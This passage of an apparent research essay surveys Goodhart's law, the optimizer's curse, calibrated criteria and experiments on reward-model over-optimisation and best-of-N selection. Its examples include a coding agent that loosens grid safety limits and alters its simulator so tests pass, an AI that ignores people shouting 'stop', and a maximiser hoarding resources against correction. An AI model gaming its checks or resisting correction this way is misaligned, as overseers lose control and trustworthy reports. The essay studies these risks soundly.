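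This supports the commenter on siren worlds, who saw no reason to think the top of $B$ would be worse than a random acceptable world. But it concerns expected value, and the share of bad outcomes can still rise. Suppose one option scores 10, with an error of 2 in either direction, and another scores 20, with an error of 30 in either direction. The second has the higher expected value, but it is worth $-10$ half of the time, while the first is always worth at least 8.

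Armstrong then argued that people who invoke Goodhart's law are not so ignorant. They usually mean that maximising the criterion makes things worse than some default course of action would. Written out, that belief is

$$E[W \mid \text{default}] - E[W \mid \text{maximise } B] > E[B \mid \text{maximise } B] - E[B \mid \text{default}] \geq 0.$$

What the criterion leaves out must fall by more than the score rises. If some $W$ meets this condition, $-W$ can't, so the symmetry between $W$ and $-W$ no longer holds and the agent should no longer maximise $B$ alone. A more capable agent can raise the score further, so what the criterion leaves out must fall further to meet the condition.

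His example is a nail factory scored on how many straight pieces of metal it makes. Suppose it makes 100 pieces by default, 90 of them proper nails, and a powerful maximiser makes 1,000 pieces, none of them nails. The mirror image of wanting nails would be wanting twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. By that measure, the maximiser raises the value from 110 to 2,000. But nobody wants that, so the two directions of error aren't equally plausible.

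A commenter objected that knowing the maximising plan is worse than the default rules out very little. An agent could choose a different plan that scores 99 instead of 100 and exploits the criterion in its own way. Unless the agent knows that the two plans' errors are related, it has learned nothing about the new one. The commenter suggested adding the same condition for every plan that scores too well, but thought this might just be a complicated way of describing a satisficer. Armstrong had already said that the agent would need other information to find a good goal, and that his point was only that even this little knowledge changes what the agent should do.

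The siren-worlds commenter also asked for reasons to believe that maximising does harm. Armstrong's argument shows how an agent should act on that belief, but the reasons for holding it have to come from elsewhere.

### Reasons to expect a direction

No reason can apply to every possible set of values. If maximising $B$ lowered every possible $A$ on average, it would lower both $A$ and $-A$, which is impossible. So the reasons have to concern what people care about or how they build criteria.

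One reason is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. A participant in the discussion of *All I know is Goodhart* argued that when something is far above the level it would reach by chance, a large disturbance is more likely to lower it than raise it. The ten fields of apples are an example. Another participant thought power mattered more, because an effective maximiser of the wrong goal gathers resources for itself, and people then can't use them to correct the outcome or get what they want in some other way.

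Another reason is that criteria often reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the criterion also gives some credit for the step before the goal, the agent can average $M/20$ per unit of time by staying at that step forever. That beats going on to the goal if each round trip takes much more than 20 units of time. The agent then scores highest by never reaching the goal, like a miser who keeps saving for a house and never buys one.

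Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, gave a more general reason, which doesn't require the criterion to favour anything bad. They compared two agents. One acts with no information about the world or people's values, and the other knows the world perfectly and maximises an arbitrary goal. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and stay down. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to score well, and almost none of the arrangements that score well would suit people.

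In a simplified version, suppose 90% of random actions lead to one of 100 ordinary outcomes, all acceptable, and the other 10% lead to one of 9,900 strange outcomes, all bad. The criterion gives each outcome a random score. An action chosen at random is bad 10% of the time. The highest-scoring of 100 random actions is bad about 14% of the time, compared with about 50% for 1,000 actions and about 90% for 10,000. The highest-scoring outcome overall has a 99% chance of being bad, because 9,900 of the 10,000 outcomes are bad.

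The scores here are unrelated to true value, yet strong selection does much worse than no selection. The earlier ceiling at the base rate doesn't apply because the errors aren't independent across candidates. All the actions that lead to the same ordinary outcome share one score, so drawing that outcome again doesn't give it another chance to rank first, while each new strange outcome gets a new score and so adds another chance that a strange outcome will.

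A criterion with some information about true value can do better, and Marklund and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much information it needs. In their simplest model, each outcome is safe with some probability, independently of the others, and is attainable with some probability that doesn't depend on whether it is safe. People must fix the criterion before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and 90% of random policies are safe. The criterion must then contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what is safe, or the maximiser will end in a safe outcome less than half of the time and be less safe than an agent that acts at random.

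That is only about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to need far more, since describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and a criterion might have to cover millions or billions of safe outcomes in case most were unattainable. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is judged by a criterion that counts outages and simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Anyone who foresaw these changes could forbid them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that nobody can list every such failure in advance.

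The limit is so high because, in the model, the value of one outcome can't be predicted from the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledged this and extended the proof to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value. The limit then depends on how often the agent can reach a group. They argued that the agent can still only rarely do so, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That assumption seems doubtful for a group like "everyone is healthy", which people could reach by many routes. If a capable agent could reach any such group half of the time, the limit in the example would fall from 2.3 million bits to about five.

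They also proved that weaker optimisation can help, and called this Goldilocks' Law. However little information people can supply, some criterion and some degree of optimisation will do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies do not always turn out equally well. A KL penalty sets the degree of optimisation by keeping the agent near those policies. The theorem shows that a suitable level exists, but people would still have to find it.

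### When neglected goods improve together

These results change if a high score depends on the goods that the criterion leaves out. Suppose bananas need bees, the bees live in the apple orchards, and each field of apples supports two fields of bananas. The farm must then satisfy $x \leq 2y$ as well as $x + y \leq 20$. An owner who maximises bananas gets 13.3 fields of them, has to keep 6.7 fields of apples, and ends up with a value of 26.7, compared with 22 at the start.

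If apples are random within the range that each number of bananas allows, the results are:

| Fields of bananas | Average value | Share worth less than 15 | Share worth less than 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 37.5% | 55% |
| 5 | 22.5 | 20% | 48% |
| 10 | 25 | 0% | 20% |
| 13.3 | 26.7 | 0% | 0% |

Now a stricter search is better on average, and its share of bad farms is never larger if the line between good and bad is below 26.7, the value of the farm with the most bananas. With a higher line, a stricter search still finds a larger share of bad farms. If farms worth less than 28 count as bad, the bad share rises from 70% when the search requires no bananas to 100% when it requires 13.3 fields of them, because the strictest search also excludes the farms with the most apples. Apples and bananas still compete for land, and the criterion still ignores apples. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's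 theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that giving up some of a neglected good always makes room for more of a measured one. Here, once the orchards are only just large enough, removing apples also reduces the bananas.

The protection keeps only as many apples as the bananas need, though the owner would be better off with 20 fields of apples, which would make the farm worth 40. It also ends if the search finds a substitute for the orchards. If somebody invents a machine that pollinates bananas, the search for the most bananas removes the orchards and returns a farm worth 20. A more capable search is more likely to find such a machine, so bananas may depend on apples in every farm the owner has seen but not in the one that scores highest.

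## Is the fault in the criterion or in the strength of selection?

The search for bananas went wrong when it became capable enough to find a pollinating machine, but only because the criterion ignored apples. The commenter on siren worlds would have blamed the criterion, and Armstrong would have blamed the strength of the search. Changing one factor at a time is one way to test the two diagnoses. The table shows how each change affects the bad share in the concealment example, where a small fraction of outcomes are bad but score 10, and every other outcome's score equals its true value.

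| Threshold | Exact criterion | One outcome in a million is deceptive | One in a thousand is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0002% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.07% | 43% |
| 4 | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| 5 | 0% | 78% | almost 100% |

Almost all the harm comes from combining a flawed criterion with a strict threshold. With an exact criterion, no threshold does any harm. Replacing the exact criterion with the worst one in the table raises the bad share by 0.2 percentage points at a threshold of 0 and by 97 points at a threshold of 4. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means the 97 points can't be divided between the flaw and the strict threshold, because removing either one eliminates almost all of them.

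A flaw in the criterion interacts with the strength of selection when the flaw is rare in the source and common among the highest scores. By contrast, independent, log-concave errors do no harm at any threshold, and a criterion negatively correlated with true value does harm even under weak selection.

A better criterion still helps a great deal. At a threshold of 4, making deceptive outcomes a thousand times rarer cuts the bad share from 97% to 3%. But even with a better criterion, the search does worse than a random draw once the threshold is high enough. This happens above about 3.1 when one outcome in a thousand is deceptive, about 4.8 when one in a million is, and about 6 when one in a billion is.

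The same is true of best-of-N. If deceptive outcomes always rank first, the risk of picking one depends only on their frequency multiplied by N, so making the pool a thousand times larger cancels a thousandfold improvement in the criterion. Designers who improve a criterion and then use it to search a much larger pool may end up no safer than before.

### A criterion that is safe at any threshold

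A criterion doesn't have to be exact to be safe. Suppose it is the correct probability that an outcome is good, so that 90% of the outcomes scoring 0.9 are good, and likewise for every other score:

$$P(A \geq a \mid B = b) = b \quad \text{for every } b.$$

Now compare a loose threshold $c_0$ with a strict one $c_1$. Every outcome in the band between them scores less than $c_1$, so more than $1-c_1$ of the band is bad. Every outcome that passes the strict threshold scores at least $c_1$, so at most $1-c_1$ of those are bad:

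$$s(c_1) \;\leq\; 1-c_1 \;<\; s_{\text{band}}.$$

The loose threshold's bad share is a weighted average of these two shares, so it is at least $s(c_1)$. A stricter threshold therefore never raises the bad share. Likewise, if the candidates are independent draws, a larger pool never raises the chance that best-of-N picks a bad one. The top scorer's probability of being bad is one minus its score, and adding candidates never lowers the top score.

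The proof assumes nothing about heavy tails, trade-offs or deception, because a calibrated criterion already accounts for them. In the concealment example, a calibrated criterion would give a probability of zero to every outcome that now scores 10.

This strongly supports the commenter. Whenever the share of bad outcomes rises with the threshold, some higher-scoring outcomes must be bad more often than some lower-scoring ones, so the criterion ranks them in the wrong order. In that sense the criterion is always at fault. But the searcher may be unable to correct the order, and then the only remedy is to select less strongly.

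The guarantee also applies only to the line $a$ used to calculate the criterion's probability. If $a$ separates good outcomes from disappointing ones, a stricter threshold can still raise the share of catastrophes.

A criterion calibrated only for expected value guarantees nothing about the bad share. Suppose a firm predicts what each bookkeeper will be worth, and its predictions are right on average. Everyone with a prediction of 5 is worth 5. Among those with a prediction of 8, nine in ten are worth 10 and one in ten is worth −10. If the two groups are the same size, raising the threshold from 5 to 8 raises the average worth of a hire from 6.5 to 8 but also doubles the bad share, from 5% to 10%.

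### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a person who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person's average disappointment is 0.85. With 30 options, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes, the disappointment is about two standard deviations.

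Disappointment is different from a bad choice. In this example, the choice does no harm, since the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which fixed an error in their simulation, gives figures for three options with different true values:

| Gap between true values, in standard deviations of the error | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
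| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the person overestimates the chosen option by half a standard deviation on average but still picks the best one about three times in four. So the optimizer's curse alone doesn't support the claim that a narrower search finds a larger share of bad outcomes.

A narrower search can find a larger share of bad outcomes if some estimates are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth \$10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of \$2. The other five are worth −\$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of \$100. All the estimates are unbiased, but choosing the action with the highest estimate gives a bad one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a random draw. With only one action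 of each kind, the same rule gives the bad one 38% of the time, so in this example selection helps with two actions and does harm with ten. The share of bad choices can exceed the base rate here because the bad actions' estimates have larger errors.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about true value and combine it with a *prior*, a probability distribution for what options are worth before anyone has evaluated them. If both are normal, the corrected estimate is

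$$\mu + \frac{v}{v+e^2}\,(\text{estimate}-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the prior and $e$ is the standard deviation of the error.

Suppose the ability of bookkeepers averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. One applicant scores 75 on a long test with an error of 5, and another scores 90 in a short interview with an error of 20. The formula keeps 80% of the first applicant's distance from the average and 20% of the second's, so the corrected estimates are 70 and 58, and the tested applicant now ranks higher. The interviewed applicant has a 19% chance of being below average, while the tested applicant's chance is about four in a million.

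If every estimate is equally noisy, this formula moves all of them towards the average by the same proportion, so the same option still ranks first. The firm will make the same hires but will no longer be disappointed on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to estimate what a selected option is worth or to avoid regret over missing a better one.

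With other kinds of error, the correction can change the order even if the searcher can't tell which estimates are noisier. *AISC team report*, written by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, gives an example in which true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and the errors are normal, with a standard deviation that varies at random between actions. Very high scores almost always come from actions with large errors, so at those scores the expected true value falls back towards the average of the source. The best choice is therefore an action with a moderate score. When the team took errors from three separate clusters, the expected true value rose and fell several times as the score increased.

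A searcher who knew these curves could still maximise fully, as long as it maximised the expected true value rather than the raw score. The team concluded that full maximisation is the best policy for a searcher with ideal beliefs.

### Where calibration is hardest to check

The correction depends on the prior. The 2026 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those with statistically significant results. The raw estimates in this group were too high. The Bayesian estimates were right on average, however strict the selection, but the simulation had supplied the correct prior. In the 2025 version, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues warned that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so under selection. They work at Meta and can compare a prior with many earlier experiments, but most searchers know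 much less about their sources.

Calibration also has to hold among the extreme outcomes the search reaches, where there is least data. Suppose one outcome in a million is deceptive, and a searcher checks the true value of 100,000 outcomes drawn at random. About 90% of such samples contain no deceptive outcome, so the criterion appears exact, but 78% of the outcomes accepted at a threshold of 5 are still bad.

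The searcher would learn much more by checking outcomes that had passed the threshold. At a threshold of 5, three checks would reveal at least one bad outcome 99% of the time. A participant in the discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly recommended scrutinising the most promising options hardest and trying to show that they aren't as good as they look. A firm can do this by giving its top applicants a trial period. But in Armstrong's thought experiment the approved world becomes real, so nobody can try it first.

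Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). A learner that keeps checking its estimates against results will stop relying on a kind of estimate that has often been too high, but this protects it only where it has seen many results. Bayesian methods usually also rely on the assumption that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Demski thought this unrealistic, because the learner is a small part of the world, and the world is much more complicated than any model the learner can hold.

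He also doubted that averaging several imperfect criteria helps. Suppose the correct criterion has a weight of 40% and the incorrect ones share the other 60%. An option that scores 0 on the correct criterion and 100 on all the others averages 60, and beats an option that scores 55 on every one. The correct criterion needs more than half the weight to be guaranteed any influence.

Armstrong replied that this is true only if value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If losing something essential scores −1,000 on the correct criterion instead of 0, the first option averages −340 and the second is much better. His reply works if the designers know that some losses are that steep, and Armstrong said they need to include this kind of information.

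Correcting the criterion with an imperfect prior produces another imperfect criterion. *AISC team report* describes this as a second level of Goodhart's law. If a prior is wrong about only one outcome in a million, the corrected scores may still be no safer at a threshold of 5 than those in the third column of the first table.

### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, named the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law *Goodhart's Curse*. According to Arbital, people who try to give a powerful AI their values end up giving it an approximation. Even if the approximation is unbiased everywhere, the options that score highest on it will tend to be ones it overrates. These are especially likely to come from areas where the AI learned human values badly, because the errors there are largest. A more powerful AI searches more options, so it finds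 smaller flaws in the approximation.

One possible remedy is to have the AI treat its criterion as an uncertain estimate of what people want and avoid options it is unsure about. Yudkowsky replies that the AI's uncertainty is about the formal target its designers wrote down, so as it learns more, its estimate gets closer to that target. If the target differs from what people value, learning doesn't correct the difference, and the AI becomes confident in the wrong answer.

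In Arbital's example, designers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people say and do as evidence, so it listens when they warn it against something. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that, by its definition, the best thing to do is feed people heroin. It now learns nothing new when people shout "stop". Its early uncertainty had kept it from acting on the flaw in its target, and better knowledge removed that protection.

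This is a good argument against relying on the AI's own uncertainty, but it doesn't show how bad the selected option will be. The curse explains why an option's score exceeds its true value, and that gap can widen while true value keeps rising, as happens with independent normal errors. According to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. Later theorems about tails and dependence supply some of them.

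Arbital also lists cases where a search over many options can work: the searcher has a good prior and knows the size of the errors, the estimates are very precise, the errors are mostly shared by all the options, or the best option is ahead by more than the uncertainty. Shared errors are harmless because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Improve the criterion or limit selection?

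The two camps are closer than they appear in the 2014 exchange. According to Demski, Armstrong later argued that an AI that properly accounted for all human uncertainty about values would have no Goodhart problem left, which is close to the commenter's position. Demski doubted this. He was drawn to quantilizers because they allow stronger selection as confidence in the criterion increases. In his view, how hard to search depends on how good the criterion is, which fits the interaction in the first table.

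In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Sven Neth asks when fully optimising an incomplete criterion makes things worse than at the start. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model but rejects their compactness condition, partly because it excludes every measure of value that has a floor. His own condition, *Actual Balance*, holds when the criterion ignores some good that is now above its minimum, and every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. The farm with 20 fields meets this condition, because it starts with ten fields of apples and a value of 22, and no farm without apples is worth more than 20. Fully optimising for bananas must therefore leave the owner worse off.

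Neth also shows how to value a better criterion. The best possible farm is worth 40 and a full search for bananas leaves one worth 20, so learning the true value of apples is worth up to 20 to the owner. If the owner would otherwise have stopped at ten fields of bananas, with a farm worth 30, that knowledge is worth only 10. Searching less is therefore a partial substitute for improving the criterion, and a better criterion is worth more to someone who intends to search harder.

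*Take Goodhart Seriously* makes the case for a limit on optimisation in general-purpose AI. It argues that improving the criterion can't be enough, for two reasons. People's preferences are vague, depend on context and sometimes conflict, so no formal objective captures them fully. And even a perfect objective would not fully determine what a trained model does, because:

- the model can represent only some of the possible ways of behaving;
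- it learns from a finite and often biased sample of situations;
- training stops before it finds the best solution.

The paper argues that because nobody can write down true value, nobody can measure how the errors are distributed or predict where further optimisation will start to do harm. It recommends stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent.

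The argument that misspecification is unavoidable is convincing, but the argument that it leads to harm is weaker. The paper calls the strong Goodhart regime a plausible default because errors can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves open. But the theorems it relies on cover particular families of distributions, and an unavoidable error can still be harmless. The recommended margin is also hard to set, because the point it should precede is unknown. Developers could choose a very cautious limit, but they would give up benefits without knowing whether they had to.

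### Early stopping

Machine learning developers can find such a point by testing a model on cases it wasn't trained on. At first, training improves the model's performance on both its training examples and new cases. As training continues, the model also learns accidental features of its examples, and its performance on new cases stops improving and often gets worse. This is called *overfitting*. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) connects it with the optimizer's curse. A decision that minimises the average loss in a sample will, on average, have a higher loss outside it, because the choice has partly fitted the sample's errors.

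To limit overfitting, developers set aside some examples, called a *validation set*, and test the model on them during training. They stop training when performance on these examples starts to fall, even if the training score is still rising. This early stopping limits selection, but it needs a second criterion that is more reliable than the first. One sceptic in the siren-worlds thread in effect proposed a validation set for human values, by suggesting that the AI be given only half of the requirements and the results checked against the other half.

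The comparison is weaker where nobody has such a second criterion. New photographs with correct labels are a fair test of a model that labels photographs, but a second inspector may be open to the same manipulation as the first. A validation set also loses its value if developers use it to choose among very many models, because it then becomes part of the criterion.

Larger models don't always overfit more. Restricting a model's size can prevent overfitting, but models with far more parameters than training examples often predict new cases well. A model with roughly as many parameters as examples can do worse than a smaller or a much larger one.

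Neth's preferred remedy is early stopping without a validation set, which he calls *chill optimization*. People build the best proxy they can, optimise it until they notice that things are getting worse, then stop and try to build a better one. They need to know whether true value is rising or falling, but don't have to measure it. Neth admits that this can be hard, because harm may appear only after a delay, or something unrelated may cause a decline that people blame on the optimisation. With a capable AI, the method also requires that the AI let people switch it off.

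## Experiments with language models and learned criteria

An experiment on the commenter's question needs a criterion, several levels of selection strength, and a measure of true value that doesn't depend on the criterion. Without that measure, people couldn't tell whether outcomes were getting worse. Testing a single level can show that some accepted outcomes are bad, but not whether a stricter search would have returned a larger share of them. The experiment should also include outcomes drawn without selection, to show the base rate of bad ones.

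In the thread on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, the sceptic proposed an experiment of this kind, in which the AI is given only half of people's requirements. The stated half is the criterion, and the hidden half stands in for true value. Suppose a firm has ten requirements for a bookkeeper and advertises five of them, chosen at random. It could compare applicants who meet at least three of the advertised requirements with applicants who meet all five, and count how many of the hidden requirements each group meets. If the second group meets fewer, strict selection on the stated requirements has a downside. Choosing at random probably makes the test too easy, because the requirements people forget to state in practice are likely to be the ones that are hard to describe.

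In the same thread, a commenter thought that marketing worlds were just a case of overfitting. Armstrong agreed that the ideas were close, but said that the search fits the wrong target, people's approval, rather than fitting the right target badly. In an experiment, new labels from the same people would reveal a bad fit but not a wrong target.

### Wrong answers to school mathematics problems

In school mathematics, true value is easy to measure because a final answer is either right or wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 such problems as the GSM8K dataset. They trained a language model to write solutions, had it write 100 for each training problem, and marked each solution by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the *verifier*, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They answered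 new problems by best-of-N, with the verifier's estimate as the criterion. The first model wrote a pool of solutions to each problem, and the one with the highest estimate became the answer.

With models of 6 billion parameters, the share of problems solved rose until the pool reached 400 solutions and then began to fall. A problem went unsolved when the search picked a wrong answer, so beyond 400 solutions a larger pool made a bad pick more likely. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to solutions that fool the verifier. The model that wrote them had not been trained to fool it. They were ordinary mistakes that happened to score well, and a larger pool was more likely to contain one.

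If the verifier's estimates had been the correct probabilities for every problem, a larger pool could never have raised the chance of a wrong pick. So the verifier must have been too confident about the solutions it ranked first on some problems. This could happen even if its estimates were right on average across all problems. Suppose solutions with an estimate of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten overall, but on one hard problem the correct solutions get 0.6 and a rare wrong one gets 0.9. A larger pool is more likely to contain that wrong solution, which the verifier would then rank first.

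Moderate selection, picking from 100 solutions, improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With small training sets it brought no benefit, so the value of searching depended on the quality of the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues could also improve results by taking a majority vote among the highest-ranked solutions instead of using only the top one. A wrong answer that the verifier ranks too highly is then chosen only if other highly ranked solutions reach the same answer. Their measure of true value was also imperfect, because some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

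Huang and colleagues found the rise and fall in accuracy in 2025 on the same set of problems, using an OpenAssistant reward model as the criterion and several language models as sources. Accuracy is again one minus the chance of a bad pick. While accuracy fell, the scores of the selected answers kept rising, so a developer who watched only the scores would have seen steady improvement.

Their theory also shows how far best-of-N can fall behind their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, when the target makes a few answers far more likely than the source does but the average increase is small. Whatever N a developer chooses, in some such case best-of-N falls short of the target by roughly $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the typical size of the reward model's errors. InferenceTimePessimism falls short by at most roughly $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001,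 the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for InferenceTimePessimism. Huang and colleagues noted that, in practice, even InferenceTimePessimism may get worse as N grows if it starts out better than its guarantee, but it won't drop below the guarantee.

Accuracy doesn't always start to fall within the range of search sizes researchers test. *VerifierQ* (2024) describes a verifier trained with a technique from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. On GSM8K, its accuracy kept improving as the number of solutions per problem grew. The language model was small, with 1.1 billion parameters. On MATH, a harder set of problems, every verifier in the comparison did worse than a simple majority vote. The GSM8K result shows a larger search returning fewer wrong answers, but not what would happen with a still larger pool.

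### Reward models as criterion and as judge

Most answers that people want from a language model aren't simply right or wrong, and asking people to judge enough of them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used 90,000 of these choices to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. A small model's score was then the criterion, and the gold model's score was the measure of true value.

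They optimised a language model against the criterion in two ways. One was best-of-N. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. In both cases, the average gold score rose at first and then fell. To describe the curves, they measured how far optimisation had moved the answers from those of the original model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N the divergence is about $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. The average gold score, set to zero for the original model, followed

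$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \ln d).$$

In each formula, the first coefficient reflects how fast the score rises early on, and the second reflects how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers. The formula then predicted the results well in an experiment with up to 60,000. They warned that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails when $d$ is close to zero.

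The formulas also imply that, past the peak, there is a long stretch in which a stricter search does worse than a moderate one but better than no search. For best-of-N, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 100 answers, the average would return to its unselected level only at about 5 million answers, provided the formula still held there. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

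Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha'$ was almost the same for every size and only $\beta'$ changed. The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha'/\beta' - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta'$ makes it higher and moves it to a larger $d$. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

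Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gave better answers but gained less from optimisation. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the criterion's scores were too high by almost the same amount for both. This is some evidence against the idea that a stronger model makes over-optimisation worse, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, ending the optimisation sooner without improving the gold score at the same distance.

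Independent normal error can't produce these curves, because average true value would then always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the error had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law applied.

The experiment's main weakness is that a model also produces the gold score, so an answer that exploits one of that model's mistakes counts as excellent. The small models were trained on the gold model's labels, without added noise, so they could differ from it only because of their limited size, data and training, which in Armstrong's terms means they fitted the right target badly. The experiment can't show what happens when people approve of bad answers, which is how a marketing world would succeed.

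It also reports only averages, so the falling gold score doesn't show whether the bad share rose.

### Where the curve turns

A developer who wants to stop at the peak needs to know what shapes the curve can take. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, for best-of-N and similar methods, the curve of average true value turns at most once for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. The curve can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

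That is too strong. Suppose answers are either good or bad, and the criterion ranks them as follows. The bottom half are bad, those from there up to the top 1% are good, those in the top 1% are bad, and those in the top 0.01% are good again. Best-of-N then returns a good answer with probability

$$0.99^N - 0.5^N + 1 - 0.9999^N.$$

| Pool size | Chance of a good pick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 6 | 93% |
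| 500 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

The curve turns twice, although the example satisfies all the theorem's assumptions. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if average true value changes direction at most once from the bottom of the criterion's ranking to the top. Without some reason to believe this condition is met, a developer can't rely on a few test points. Someone who tried pools of 6 and 100,000 here would not learn that a pool of 500 almost always gives a bad answer.

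Khalaf and colleagues also gave conditions for the turning point. The simplest is for a search that gives each answer a weight of $e^{\lambda B}$, where $B$ is its score and a larger $\lambda$ means stronger selection. Average true value then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_\lambda[A] = \operatorname{Cov}_\lambda(A, B).$$

The covariance is over the answers the search returns at its current strength. Selecting slightly more strongly helps as long as the higher-scoring answers among these still tend to be better. This condition is used for soft best-of-N, which picks from a pool partly at random. Checking the condition requires true scores for a sample of answers, so using it amounts to early stopping with a validation set.

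One of their experiments used a deliberately faulty criterion. They took 60,000 answers to a single request and set true value equal to the criterion score, except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true value. When the fault affected the top 5%, a well-tuned soft best-of-N gave an average true value about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N, starting from pools of around 50. The experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how common such faults are.

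In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 requests and took the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. The criteria for selecting answers were small reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% noise in the labels. Where the average true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger, tuning the strength of selection recovered the peak. Where the criterion conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best choice was not to select at all. Like Gao and colleagues, they measured average reward and used a model to score it.

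### How often over-optimisation happens

The commenter asked for a reason to believe that narrow searches do worse as a rule, and a collection of examples can't establish that. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) generated many small simulated environments and many criteria, and counted results across them. In each environment, an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The environments were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, networks of up to 512 randomly connected states, and branching trees.

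For each environment, the researchers drew two reward functions at random, one of which was the true reward. The criteria were ten mixtures of the two, ranging from the true reward to the other function. They optimised for each mixture at 27 levels of pressure and recorded the agent's average true return, which is the total true reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less.

Of 30,400 cases, 19.3% showed over-optimisation, meaning that full optimisation gave a lower true return than some weaker level tested. So a stricter search usually did no harm in these environments, but harm was far from rare.

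The 19.3% figure isn't an estimate for real criteria. Some of the mixtures were close to the true reward by construction, which lowers the figure. Small grids also offer fewer strange ways to score well than the world a capable AI could act in. On the other hand, people usually design a criterion with the true goal in mind, whereas the second function here was random. The study also counted drops from the peak, so a case could count as over-optimisation even if the agent ended up much better than it began. It measured average return, so it doesn't show how the share of bad outcomes changed.

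Karwowski and colleagues explained the drops geometrically, much like the example of the farm with 20 fields. Once something has run out, the agent can raise its score only by trading one thing for another. True value then falls if the criterion favours the wrong trade, but keeps rising if it favours the right one, even if the criterion is inaccurate in other ways.

A real environment has many such limits, and each time the agent reaches another one it changes direction, which creates a new risk that true value will fall. Over-optimisation therefore becomes more likely as pressure increases, and less likely as the criterion gets closer to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also found that over-optimisation was less severe for agents that gave little weight to future rewards. They used the geometry to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall in true value.

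### Programs that pass the visible tests

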